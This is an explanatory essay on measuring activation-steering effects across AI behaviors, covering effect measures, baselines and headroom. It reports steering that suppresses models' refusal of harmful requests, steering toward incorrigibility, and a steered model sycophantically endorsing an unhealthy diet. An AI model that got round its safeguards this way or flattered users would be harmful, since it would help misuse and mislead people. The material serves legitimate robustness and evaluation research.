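# Comparing how strongly interventions change different AI behaviors when baselines and scales differ

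## What is being compared, and why the ranking can reverse

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers alter the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, usually by adding a fixed vector to them. Different vectors can make the model flatter users less or refuse fewer requests.

Papers on steering often test several behaviors at once, and their results can be used to rank the behaviors by how well steering works on each. Such a ranking might put sycophancy above refusal, for example. The ranking partly reflects real differences between behaviors. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 datasets and found that the effect varied widely across datasets, and that much the same datasets responded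 well in both models. But the ranking also depends on how often each behavior occurred before steering, and on the formula that combines the measurements before and after steering into one number. Changing the formula can reverse the order even when the data stay the same.

### Making and adding a steering vector

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a now-popular method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). It starts from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behavior and the other with the answer that shows its opposite. For example, a question about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One prompt ends with the letter for "yes" and the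 other with the letter for "no".

The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, records the activations at the answer letter in one chosen layer, and subtracts. A single difference contains a good deal that is peculiar to that question. Averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels most of it and leaves a direction that goes with the behavior:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two answers. While the model writes a reply, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to the activations x in the chosen layer, at every position after the user's prompt:

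x′ = x + αv

The number α is the coefficient, or multiplier. A positive α steers the model toward the behavior, a negative α steers it away, and a larger magnitude steers it more strongly. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat (a small chat model from Meta) with the sycophancy vector at a coefficient of 2 called it a great idea, and at −2 would not recommend the diet. Panickssery and colleagues had to limit the coefficient's size because large values degraded the text.

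The dose is how hard the experimenter steers, and it depends on more than the coefficient α. The amount added is α times the length of v, and vectors for different behaviors have different lengths. Panickssery and colleagues therefore rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviors. Even with this rescaling, coefficients are not comparable between models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) gave every vector a length of one but chose coefficients of about 2000 for Google's Gemma 2 27B and 200 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller at the layer they steered.

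### Two behaviors and three readouts

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is correct. Kelkar and colleagues tested it with philosophical questions. Each question states the user's view and offers two answers, and the model counts as sycophantic when it picks the one that matches that view.

Refusal means declining to do what the user asked. Unlike with sycophancy, nobody wants to eliminate refusal entirely, because a model should decline to help someone break into a friend's account. Efforts to reduce refusal usually target needless refusal, also called false refusal, where the request was harmless. Some replies are hard to classify. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) includes a reply that warns that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time there. The study uses a second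 language model to sort replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, and counts each partial refusal as half a refusal. Ten full and four partial refusals on 200 harmless prompts therefore give a false refusal rate of (10 + 2)/200, or 6%.

That figure is an example of the simplest readout, the rate: the share of prompts on which the model shows the behavior.

A second readout is the logit margin. Before a model produces a word or answer letter, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. The margin is the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the alternative. If only two answers are considered, a margin m corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so margins of 0, 1 and 3 correspond to 50%, 73% and 95%. Some papers report the average of these probabilities over the questions instead of the margin.

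Neither readout says much about free-form text when it comes from two-choice questions, so many studies add a judge score. Another language model reads each reply and rates it under a written rubric. The rubrics do not share a range. Panickssery and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used 0 to 4, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) has a scale from 0 to 100. A fall of one point is a different event in each. (Judges also have faults of their own as measuring instruments.)

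One study can contain all of these. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports how often the behavior-matching answer has the higher logit, the average difference between the two logits, and a judge's verdict on open-ended replies. It would be convenient if the choice made no difference to the ranking. It does make one, even within a single behavior. Kelkar and colleagues compared a CAA vector built from sycophancy data with ready-made vectors for personas such as "Skeptic", and reported both margins and rates:

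| Model and vector | Change in average margin | Change in sycophancy rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 |
| Gemma, Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 |
| Qwen, CAA | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Qwen, Devil's Advocate | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Qwen, Judge | −1.70 | −4.4 |

On Gemma, CAA is ahead of Skeptic by margin but behind it by rate. I would not rely much on Skeptic's lead in rate, which is about two answers in a test set of 300.

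The gap is larger on Qwen, where the Devil's Advocate vector lowers the margin more than CAA does but lowers the rate by four points less. This happens because the rate changes only when an answer's margin crosses zero. A drop from 0.5 to −0.5 changes the answer, but a larger drop from 5 to 3 leaves it sycophantic.

Comparisons between behaviors have the same problem. Raj steered seven behaviors in four models, choosing layers and coefficients on two-choice questions, and then had a judge score free-form replies for three of the behaviors, with 24 prompts for each. Negative steering lowered the sycophancy score from 2.29 to 1.35, and positive steering raised it to 2.77. The refusal score fell in both directions, from 2.62 to 2.25 under negative steering and to 2.51 under positive steering. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that published vectors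 increased refusal when measured by multiple-choice margins but not in open-ended text, and increased sycophancy only in open-ended text.

### Baselines, headroom, floors and ceilings

A model's baseline rate is how often it shows a behavior on a given set of prompts before it is steered, and its steered rate is how often it shows that behavior on the same prompts when steered. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) sets four requirements for a sound evaluation, including a comparison with the unsteered model and a standard way to compare behaviors.

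Baselines can differ widely between behaviors. In the two-choice tests that Panickssery and colleagues ran on Llama 2 13B Chat, the unsteered model gave an average probability of 0.22 to answers that favored coordinating with other AI systems, 0.63 to sycophantic answers and 0.78 to refusals. The headroom is the distance from this baseline to the best possible score in the intended direction. For refusal, it is 0.22 upward and 0.78 downward. A coefficient of +1 raised refusal by 0.08 and a coefficient of −1 lowered it by 0.22, so the downward push looks almost three times as effective. But the upward push covered 36% of its headroom, while the downward push covered 28%. Even for a single vector, behavior and model, the ranking depends on whether the change is measured in absolute terms or as a share of headroom.

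Near the floor or ceiling of a scale, a real change in tendency barely moves the score. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about personas such as a narcissist. As they raised the steering coefficient, the probability of persona-matching answers followed an S-curve, roughly straight in the middle and flat toward the ends. Converting margins to probabilities produces the same shape. Lowering a margin from 0 to −1 cuts the probability from 50% to 27%, but lowering it from −3 to −4 cuts the probability from 4.7% to 1.8%, about one eighth as much.

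Ceilings can hide an effect entirely. In tests by Kelkar and colleagues, Qwen's baseline sycophancy rate was 84%, so a vector meant to increase it could add at most 16 points. They treat Gemma, whose baseline was 59.7%, as the cleaner test of steering in both directions.

The lowest rate that steering can reach may also be above zero. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations, and higher baselines went with larger drops (a correlation of 0.75). Qwen3-8B fell from 57.0% to 25.3%, and the three best models all ended within a percentage point of one another. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, since the drop is calculated from the baseline. But if the method can't reduce sycophancy below about 25%, measuring headroom down to zero overstates how far the rate could have fallen.

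### The same results in two orders

Take an invented case. A team steers a model away from sycophantic agreement and away from needless refusal, and tests each on 200 prompts.

| | Sycophantic agreement | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 100 of 200 (50%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Steered rate | 60 of 200 (30%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Percentage-point change | −20 | −6 |
| Relative reduction | 20/50 = 40% | 6/8 = 75% |

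By percentage points, steering worked better on sycophancy, 20 against 6. By relative reduction, which divides the fall by the baseline, it worked better on refusal, 75% against 40%. Neither calculation is wrong. The percentage-point change gives the number of replies per hundred that came out differently, and the relative reduction gives the share of the original problem that went away. (The odds ratio, another common measure, also puts refusal first here.)

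Refusal could not have matched sycophancy's 20-point fall on the first count, because removing every needless refusal would have lowered the rate by only 8 points. Sycophancy could have matched refusal on the second count, but only by falling to 12.5%, or 25 replies in 200.

Two behaviors can differ in baseline, room to change, scale and dose, and each difference needs its own remedy. For unequal baselines, the remedy is to publish the rates before and after the intervention for both behaviors, and to choose an effect measure that fits the decision. A reader who sees only the relative changes, 40% and 75%, cannot work out that the absolute changes were 20 and 6 percentage points.

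The choice of test prompts limits how much change a test can show. If a model refuses 16 of 200 harmless prompts, at most 16 responses can improve, and no formula applied afterward can raise that limit. The team needs prompts on which the unsteered model shows each behavior often enough for a change in the intended direction to be detectable.

In the invented case, both results are rates, so they share a scale. If sycophancy were measured as a margin and refusal as a judge score, the two changes would have different units. The team could then use one readout for both behaviors or convert the changes to a unit-free form. Some readouts work for one behavior but not another. Pres and colleagues give the example of counting wedding-related words, which works for a vector that steers a model toward talking about weddings but not for an abstract behavior with no vocabulary of its own.

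The table also omits how strongly the team steered each behavior. If the team steered refusal twice as strongly, the 75% partly reflects that extra strength, whichever formula produced it. Matching the steering strengths would address this, as would comparing the behaviors at strengths that reduce the model's other abilities equally. Raj used a version of the second approach, choosing for each behavior the coefficient with the largest effect among those that kept accuracy loss on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit.

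## Deciding what "works better" should mean

"Steering works better on sycophancy than on refusal" can be a claim about how many replies change, what share of the problem goes away, how far the model's tendency moves, or how much control a given loss of quality buys. Each has its own measure. Take the invented case again, in which sycophantic agreement fell from 50% to 30% and needless refusal from 8% to 2%:

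| Question | Measure | Sycophancy | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many replies change? | Percentage-point change | −20 | −6 |
| What share of the problem goes away? | Relative reduction, or share of headroom | 40% | 75% |
| How far does the tendency move? | Log-odds shift | −0.85 | −1.45 |
| How much control does a given loss of quality buy? | Effect at a fixed quality cost | not known | not known |

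The log-odds shift is the change in ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate. A move near 0% or 100% produces a larger shift than a move of the same number of percentage points near 50%. The last row has no numbers because the rates don't measure what steering did to the rest of the output.

A company that runs a chatbot and gets complaints about individual replies needs to know the change in percentage points. For every 10,000 prompts like those in each test, it would see 2,000 fewer sycophantic replies and 600 fewer needless refusals.

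A safety team that has promised to halve every known fault needs to know the relative reduction in each. By that measure, it has kept its promise for refusal but not for sycophancy. When the aim is to make a behavior more common, the equivalent measure is the share of headroom. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026), the models were already highly corrigible, so steering them toward corrigibility changed their scores less than steering them toward incorrigibility did. The experiments therefore used the incorrigible direction. Dividing by headroom could reverse that order, as it did for refusal in Llama 2 13B Chat.

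The log-odds shift suits a researcher who wants to predict what the same vector would do on other prompts. If the refusal shift of −1.45 carried over to prompts that the model refuses half the time, the refusal rate there would fall from 50% to 19%. The formula doesn't guarantee that the shift carries over, so that has to be tested.

A developer who has to keep the product usable needs to know how much an intervention changes behavior for a fixed loss of quality, so quality has to be measured too. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) pairs each behavioral shift with a win rate, which is how often a judge model prefers the steered reply to the unsteered one. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a judge gives one score from 0 to 100 for the trait and another for coherence.

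Published claims don't always fit one of these rows. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and had a judge score how strongly each reply showed the target trait, from 0 to 100. They concluded that misalignment behaviors, a group that includes sycophancy, are among the most steerable. But they compared steering with prompting, in which the model is simply told to adopt the trait:

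| Category | Steered | Prompted (same model) |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

These figures help someone choose between a vector and a prompt, but they don't show how much steering changed any behavior, because that depends on how the model scored with neither. The comparison also didn't hold quality fixed. Average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. When Bas and Novak varied the coefficient, personas reached higher peak scores than misalignment behaviors, although misalignment behaviors had higher averages in the table. Even within this one study, then, which behaviors count as "most steerable" depends on whether they are ranked by peak scores or by those averages.

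### An early demand for comparability

Pres and colleagues (2024) require an evaluation to use open-ended text, account for the model's confidence in its words, allow comparison between behaviors, and include an informative baseline.

They supported the first two requirements with small demonstrations on Llama 2 7B Chat. In one, a system prompt told the model never to let its user change it, while a corrigibility vector pushed the other way. The steered model authorized a change to a more formal tone when the question was multiple-choice, but when asked without the answer options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

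The other demonstration used a vector for myopia, meaning a preference for immediate rewards. The steered model had to finish a sentence in which a farsighted person chooses between a car now and a better car in a year. Its sampled answer was to wait, which made the steering look like a failure. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 as the next word, so another random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer. Without steering, none of the model's ten most likely next words was myopic.

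Their own metric avoids sampling altogether. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that matches the behavior and one that opposes it. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Compute how likely the unsteered model finds each continuation, then do the same for the steered model.
2. Rescale each model's likelihoods by a reference point, the average of its most likely opposing continuation and its least likely matching one.
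3. Select the continuations on which the unsteered model's preference for the behavior was weakest, such as the bottom quarter of the matching ones and the top quarter of the opposing ones.
4. Report two averages, the rise for matching continuations and the fall for opposing ones.

The results for that quarter were:

| Intervention | Continuations scored | Rise for matching | Fall for opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
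| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | Truthful and hallucinated | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, away from hallucination | Truthful and hallucinated | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, corrigibility | Corrigible and not | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, myopia | Myopic and not | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| CAA, hallucination | Truthful and hallucinated | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, sycophancy | Truthful and hallucinated | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The metric's best feature is that it keeps the two averages separate. The vectors for corrigibility, myopia and hallucination all widened the gap between matching and opposing continuations by 0.03. The hallucination vector made matching continuations more likely and opposing ones less likely. The myopia vector made both kinds less likely, but reduced the likelihood of the opposing, farsighted ones more. That pattern might satisfy a team trying to suppress toxic text, but it would not satisfy one trying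 to promote a behavior.

The results in the first and last rows differ eightfold, but they come from different methods and both measure truthfulness, so they can't show whether steering works better for truthfulness than for sycophancy. The truthfulness result comes from inference-time intervention, which adjusts selected attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between words). The sycophancy vector was scored on truthful and hallucinated sentences, not on sycophantic text, because Pres and colleagues were following up an earlier suggestion that steering toward sycophancy might make a model less truthful. Its score of 0.01 means that it had almost no effect on truthfulness.

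Even with matched methods and suitable sentences, the rescaling would not make the rows comparable. A reference point from the same dataset does partly adjust for length and odd wording, which may lower the raw likelihoods of one behavior's continuations more than another's. But the reference point depends only on the two extremes among 100 continuations, so one peculiar sentence can move it. The steered model also has its own reference point, so if steering changes the likelihood of either extreme sentence, the rescaled scores of all the other sentences change too, even if their own likelihoods stayed the same.

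Even if both problems were fixed, a rise of 0.05 for myopia would not be equivalent to a rise of 0.05 for truthfulness, because matching and opposing continuations may lie much further apart in one dataset than in the other. The metric is more reliable for comparing two interventions on the same sentences, as in the first two rows, but that compares methods rather than behaviors.

Later benchmarks have standardized more of the testing. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) attributes the difficulty of comparing methods to differing concept definitions and data formats, and provides training and test data with the same structure across several behavioral domains. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reviews such benchmarks and still describes evaluation as fragmented, with each benchmark covering only some of the relevant dimensions. Shared formats help, but they don't determine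 whether ten points on one behavior equal ten points on another.

### What stretching the scale can change

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. "Steering works better on sycophancy than on refusal" is a claim about an interaction, because it means the effect of steering depends on the behavior. Some interactions disappear when the same results are expressed on a different scale.

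*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Whether the two improvements are equal depends on whether we measure speed or time, and neither measure is wrong.

The same thing happens with rates. Suppose steering halves two behaviors, one from 40% to 20% and the other from 10% to 5%:

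| Scale | Behavior A | Behavior B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 40% to 20% (−20 points) | 10% to 5% (−5 points) | A |
| Logarithm of the rate | −0.69 | −0.69 | Neither |
| Average replies per occurrence | 2.5 to 5 (+2.5) | 10 to 20 (+10) | B |

All three scales are monotone functions of the rate, which means that each one either preserves the order of the values or reverses it throughout. Both behaviors therefore became rarer on every scale, but which one changed more depends on the scale.

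The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus made this point about memory research in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). He imagined an experiment in which recall dropped faster in one condition than in another, and asked whether forgetting was really faster there. The answer depends on how the probability of recall relates to the quality of the stored information, which nobody observes directly. He drew four possible curves for that relation, of which two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it. In his view, a response probability matters only for what it reflects about the underlying process, so a conclusion that depends on an unknown curve is not safe.

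An interaction is removable if some monotone rescaling makes the effects equal. Most interactions that researchers report may be removable, or close to it. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*. They classified only four as clearly nonremovable, two of them by eye because the articles had left out the necessary tests. They also surveyed 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, and four of them recognized a removable interaction as removable.

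Crossover interactions remain under any monotone rescaling. The most obvious kind is a reversal of direction. If a vector lowers sycophancy from 40% to 20% and raises refusal from 10% to 15%, stretching the scale cannot turn the rise into a fall. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) cites a real example from medicine, a large British study of one type of hormone replacement therapy and cancer of the womb lining. Women of normal weight who had used the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of those who had not. Among obese women, the ratio was 0.67.

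A less obvious kind of crossover is more useful for ranking behaviors. Suppose steering lowers behavior A from 40% to 10% and behavior B from 30% to 20%. Both fall, but A starts above B and ends below it. A's fall covers the whole stretch from 30% to 20% and more on either side, so A moves further on every scale that treats the two behaviors alike. Most pairs of results are not nested in this way. A team can make the pattern more likely by choosing prompts on which the two behaviors start at about the same rate, a technique that Wagenmakers and colleagues call matching. From a shared start of 50%, a fall to 20% beats a fall to 30% whatever the scale. (They count cases where two conditions coincide as borderline, because an experiment can only show that two rates are close, not that they are equal.)

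When results don't cross over, a quick way to check whether the common measures agree is to compute the relative change twice, once for the behavior and once for its absence. In the invented case, steering multiplied the sycophancy rate by 0.6 and the refusal rate by 0.25, so its effect on refusal looks stronger. But it multiplied the rate of non-sycophantic replies by 1.4 and the rate of non-refusals by only 1.07, so by that calculation its effect on sycophancy looks stronger. Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, proved that if the two calculations agree on which effect is stronger, the difference in rates and the odds ratio agree as well. If they disagree, as here, the ranking depends on the choice of measure.

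Shannin and Brumback put the probability of such disagreement at one in six for four rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. Disagreement can arise only when both behaviors move in the same direction, which happens in half of these draws, so its probability among those cases is one in three. Real steering results are not random draws, so they could disagree more or less often.

### Whether behaviors share a scale at all

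A skeptic could argue that sycophancy and refusal may each have their own curve, whereas Loftus assumed one unknown curve for every condition of an experiment. The two rates come from different sets of prompts, and the people who wrote those prompts largely determined how often each behavior would appear. Judges also often use a separate rubric for each trait, as in the study by Bas and Novak. If every behavior can have its own curve, even the nested pattern does not show which behavior changed more, because a fall from 40% to 10% in sycophancy might be a small change in the underlying tendency and a fall from 30% to 20% in refusal a large one. Matching the baselines does not help either, because 50% on one test may not reflect the same underlying tendency as 50% on the other.

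On this view, only directions are comparable, but they can still be informative. Bas and Novak found that steering outperformed prompting by more than 60 points for hallucination, but underperformed it by 40 to 60 points for identities such as Marie Curie or a doctor. Stretching the average scores, even by a different amount for each trait, cannot reverse either result.

However, comparing only the directions of effects would discard a lot of information. Berrington de González and Cox warn that anyone who accepts only reversals as evidence of interaction will overlook important differences. The better reply to the skeptic is that the stated purpose of a comparison determines which scale to use, and that many comparisons were never meant to measure an underlying tendency.

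VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, describe a case with 100 doses of a drug and two groups of patients. The drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in the first group and from 4% to 9% in the second. The ratio is larger in the first group, 2.5 against 2.25, but giving all the doses to that group would cure three extra people, while giving them to the second would cure five. Someone who wants to cure as many people as possible should therefore use the difference in rates, and can do so without knowing the biology behind it. VanderWeele and Knol also note that when two factors both affect an outcome, an interaction must exist on some scale, so merely finding one is uninformative. They recommend reporting both the additive and the multiplicative result in most cases.

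Wagenmakers and colleagues accept claims about the observed data, such as that older people forget more over a week than younger people, but they object when a researcher extends such a claim to an underlying process.

The chatbot company that counts bad replies must also decide how harmful a needless refusal is compared with a sycophantic reply, because no effect measure includes that comparison. In the invented case, steering removed 40 sycophantic replies and 12 needless refusals from tests of equal size. The refusal vector did more good if one needless refusal does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as one sycophantic reply.

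The reply is weakest for the researcher who does want to know about tendencies. Log-odds are a natural choice there because, in a two-choice question, they are the model's own logit margin. But Wagenmakers and colleagues deny that a transformation's convenience makes it the right one, and they doubt that a single proper scale exists. A researcher can defend the claim that refusal moved further than sycophancy in log-odds on these prompts, but claiming that refusal is more steerable than sycophancy requires a further argument that log-odds measure the same thing for both behaviors.

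## Percentage points, relative reductions and headroom

Every effect measure implies something about what an equally strong intervention would do from a different starting point. A fall from 50% to 30% is equivalent to a fall from 30% to 10% in percentage points, but to a fall from 30% to 18% as a relative reduction. In the invented case, sycophancy started at 50% and needless refusal at 8%, so the team's choice of measure determines which changes in the two behaviors count as equally strong.

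The table covers five common measures, with p for the baseline rate and q for the steered rate. The last column takes the effect on sycophancy and applies it unchanged to a behavior with a baseline of 8%. (Refusal itself fell to 2%.)

| Measure | Formula | Sycophancy | Refusal | Sycophancy's effect from an 8% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point change | q − p | −20 | −6 | −12%, impossible |
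| Relative reduction | (p − q)/p | 40% | 75% | 4.8% |
| Ratio of non-occurrence | (1 − q)/(1 − p) | 1.40 | 1.07 | −29%, impossible |
| Headroom-normalized change | (p − q)/p if the best rate is zero | 40% | 75% | 4.8% |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.7% |

### What each measure holds constant

Comparing percentage-point changes across baselines assumes that an intervention would change the same number of replies per hundred from any baseline, which is impossible when the baseline is too low. The advantage of percentage points is that the changes in equal-sized groups of prompts average to the overall change. Suppose the 200 refusal prompts consist of 100 plain ones, on which refusals fell from 4 to 0, and 100 with alarming words, on which they fell from 12 to 4. The changes of 4 and 8 points average to 6, which is the overall change. The relative reductions of 100%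 and 67% average to 83%, but refusals overall fell by 75%.

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger result in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*. Among measures whose overall value is a weighted average of the subgroup values, only the difference in rates can be independent of the baseline both within subgroups and overall. For rates, the result covers only baselines from which the change is possible, so it is little help in applying a 20-point fall to refusal.

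The relative reduction treats two effects as equal when they remove the same share of occurrences. Some real interventions do remove the same share at different baselines. Colnet and colleagues use figures on blood-pressure drugs and stroke, where the drugs cut the risk by 40% both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in those with a baseline risk of 20%. In percentage points, the second group benefited about 13 times as much (8 points against 0.6). The relative reduction becomes erratic when a behavior is rare. Going from one refusal in 200 to none is a 100% reduction, and the measure is undefined when the baseline is zero.

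The ratio of non-occurrence treats two effects as equal if the share of replies without the behavior changes by the same factor. When steering reduces a behavior, that factor can be impossible to match at lower baselines. Non-sycophantic replies grew by a factor of 1.40, and no behavior with a baseline below 29% could match that, because the share of replies without it would have to exceed 100%. The ratio makes more sense for behaviors that steering increases.

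When the aim is to bring a rate down to zero, the headroom-normalized change is the same as the relative reduction. When the aim is to bring a rate up to 100%, it is (q − p)/(1 − p), which is one minus the ratio of non-occurrence. Using it also requires deciding what the best possible score is, and that decision can change the ranking. If steering could never bring sycophancy below 25%, as one of the experiments described earlier may suggest, then the fall from 50% to 30% covered 20 of the 25 available points, or 80%, which puts sycophancy ahead of refusal's 75%.

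Cohen's h compares rates after an arcsine transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Baker and Jackson (2018), in *A new measure of treatment effect for random-effects meta-analysis*, list half of h as the arcsine difference and explain that the transformation stabilizes the variance. This means the sampling noise in a transformed rate is about the same at every baseline, so an h of 0.41 is about equally easy to detect at any of them. That makes h useful for deciding how many prompts a test needs, but less useful for judging which behavior changed more, because equal noise doesn't imply equal change in the model.

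The largest possible change in Cohen's h also depends on the baseline. The largest possible fall is 1.57 from a baseline of 50% and 0.57 from 8%, so refusal fell by half of its maximum and sycophancy by about a quarter. A fall as large as sycophancy's 0.41 is impossible from a baseline below about 4%. In the invented case, sycophancy changed more than refusal when measured by h or percentage points, but refusal changed more in log-odds, which stretch the ends of the scale further than h does.

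### Refusing, complying and the cap on a ratio

Counting compliant replies instead of refusals reverses the sign of the percentage-point change and of Cohen's h but leaves their size the same. The ratio, however, changes from 0.25 for refusals to 1.07 for compliant replies.

This matters most when someone uses the ratio to make a prediction. Suppose the team wants to predict the vector's effect on harder prompts, of which the unsteered model refuses 30%. Assuming "the same relative effect" as on the 200 prompts already tested gives two different forecasts. If the ratio for refusals carries over, refusals will fall to 7.5%. If the ratio for compliance carries over, compliance will rise from 70% to 74.6%, so refusals will fall only to 25.4%.

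Doctors routinely make this kind of prediction. Huitfeldt (2022) notes in *Mindel C. Sheps* that two standard guides to medical evidence, the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines, tell clinicians to combine a patient's baseline risk with a published relative risk. The predicted risk depends on which outcome the relative risk counts, and it can exceed 100%.

A ratio also cannot exceed one divided by the baseline, as Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*. Baselines of 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% therefore allow ratios of at most 10, 5, 2 and 1.25. A vector that raised one behavior from 10% to 20% and another from 80% to 100% would have ratios of 2 and 1.25, even though the second behavior had reached its maximum. In the experiments by Kelkar and colleagues, Qwen's baseline sycophancy was 84%, so no vector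 could multiply it by more than 1.19.

The usual formula for a confidence interval ignores this cap. In one example from Chao and colleagues, 7 of 18 people develop a condition without the risk factor and all 18 develop it with the factor. The ratio is 2.57, the highest possible from that baseline, but the 95% interval extends to 4.59. The true cap is uncertain because the baseline is an estimate, but an upper bound that far above the observed cap deserves a note.

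### Headroom normalization in SteeringSafety

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, ICML, 2026) applied headroom normalization on a large scale. Its benchmark has 18 datasets covering nine areas of behavior, called perspectives. The study ran five steering methods, including CAA, on three main models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The methods targeted refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of demographic bias. Refusal here means declining harmful requests, so suppressing it is a safety failure, and the experiment tests how robust the safeguard is.

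For each dataset they took the unsteered score y and the steered score y′, where 1 is complete success in the intended direction, and averaged over the datasets in the target perspective:

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y)

Their reason is that improvement is harder from a high baseline, so the same absolute gain should count for more there. They say this makes methods comparable within a perspective.

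For a single dataset and model, though, the division can't change which method ranks first, because every method starts from the same y. It can change the ranking only when the average covers several datasets, because it gives extra weight to those with little room left to improve. Suppose one dataset has a baseline of 0.95 and another 0.60. A method that gains 3 points on the first and nothing on the second averages 30% effectiveness. A method that gains nothing on the first and 20 points on the second averages 25%, even though it corrects almost seven times as many answers if the datasets are the same size.

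The results differed widely between perspectives. ACE and DIM, the two best methods for refusal, exceeded 50% effectiveness on every model except Gemma, where no DIM setting stayed within the study's limit on disturbance to other outputs. Bias reduction was consistent but stayed below 20% even when it succeeded. The effect on hallucination depended heavily on the model. Steering barely reduced unsupported factual claims in Gemma and Qwen, but in Llama two methods improved accuracy by roughly half over the baseline.

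Siu and colleagues advise caution in comparing effectiveness across perspectives, because the baselines and remaining headroom differ. They still conclude that, for the directions they tested, suppressing refusal was substantially more effective than reducing bias or hallucination. The ranking of refusal over bias may depend on the measure used, so it is worth checking with a different one.

That requires baselines. The unsteered models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, so 3% is a reasonable assumption. For bias, Siu and colleagues describe the baselines as already high, and the steered models scored between about 0.75 and 0.95 on the data used to choose settings, so 0.85 is plausible. With an effectiveness of 50% for refusal and 20% for bias, the results would be:

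| Measure | Refusal suppression (3% to 51.5%) | Bias reduction (85% to 88%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of headroom | 50% | 20% |
| Percentage-point change | 48.5 | 3 |
| Ratio of steered to baseline score | 17.2 | 1.04 |
| Cohen's h | 1.25 | 0.09 |
| Log-odds shift | 3.5 | 0.26 |

Refusal comes first on every measure, though the gap is smallest when measured as a share of headroom. Caution about baselines is generally good advice, but their exact values hardly matter here and don't explain the ranking. For a 20% effectiveness on bias to equal a log-odds shift of 3.5, the unsteered models would have to answer fewer than 1% of the bias questions correctly.

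Three other things might change which behavior looks easiest to steer. The first is the assumption that a perfect score is attainable. If flawed questions kept the best possible bias score at 0.90, the rise from 0.85 to 0.88 would cover 60% of the true headroom and overtake refusal, though the other measures in the table would stay the same. The second is the steering method. On the data used to choose settings, ACE and DIM raised compliance to between 61% and 80% in Llama and Qwen, while the best CAA setting left it at about 4% or less in all three main models. A team that had tried only CAA would have had little reason to call refusal the easiest behavior to steer. The third is direction, because the study didn't try to increase refusal. Compliance was already below 5%, so refusal could barely rise, and earlier work had found that steering models toward refusal makes them refuse everything.

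#### Losses and side effects

Under the headroom formula, a gain and a loss of the same size can get very different values. A score that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as +0.5, but one that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 counts as −1.0, because the five-point change is divided by 0.05 instead of 0.10. A fall from 0.50 to 0.45 counts as only −0.1. The possible values run from minus infinity to 1, so one small loss near the ceiling can cancel large gains elsewhere, as when two datasets at +0.5 and one at −1.0 average to zero.

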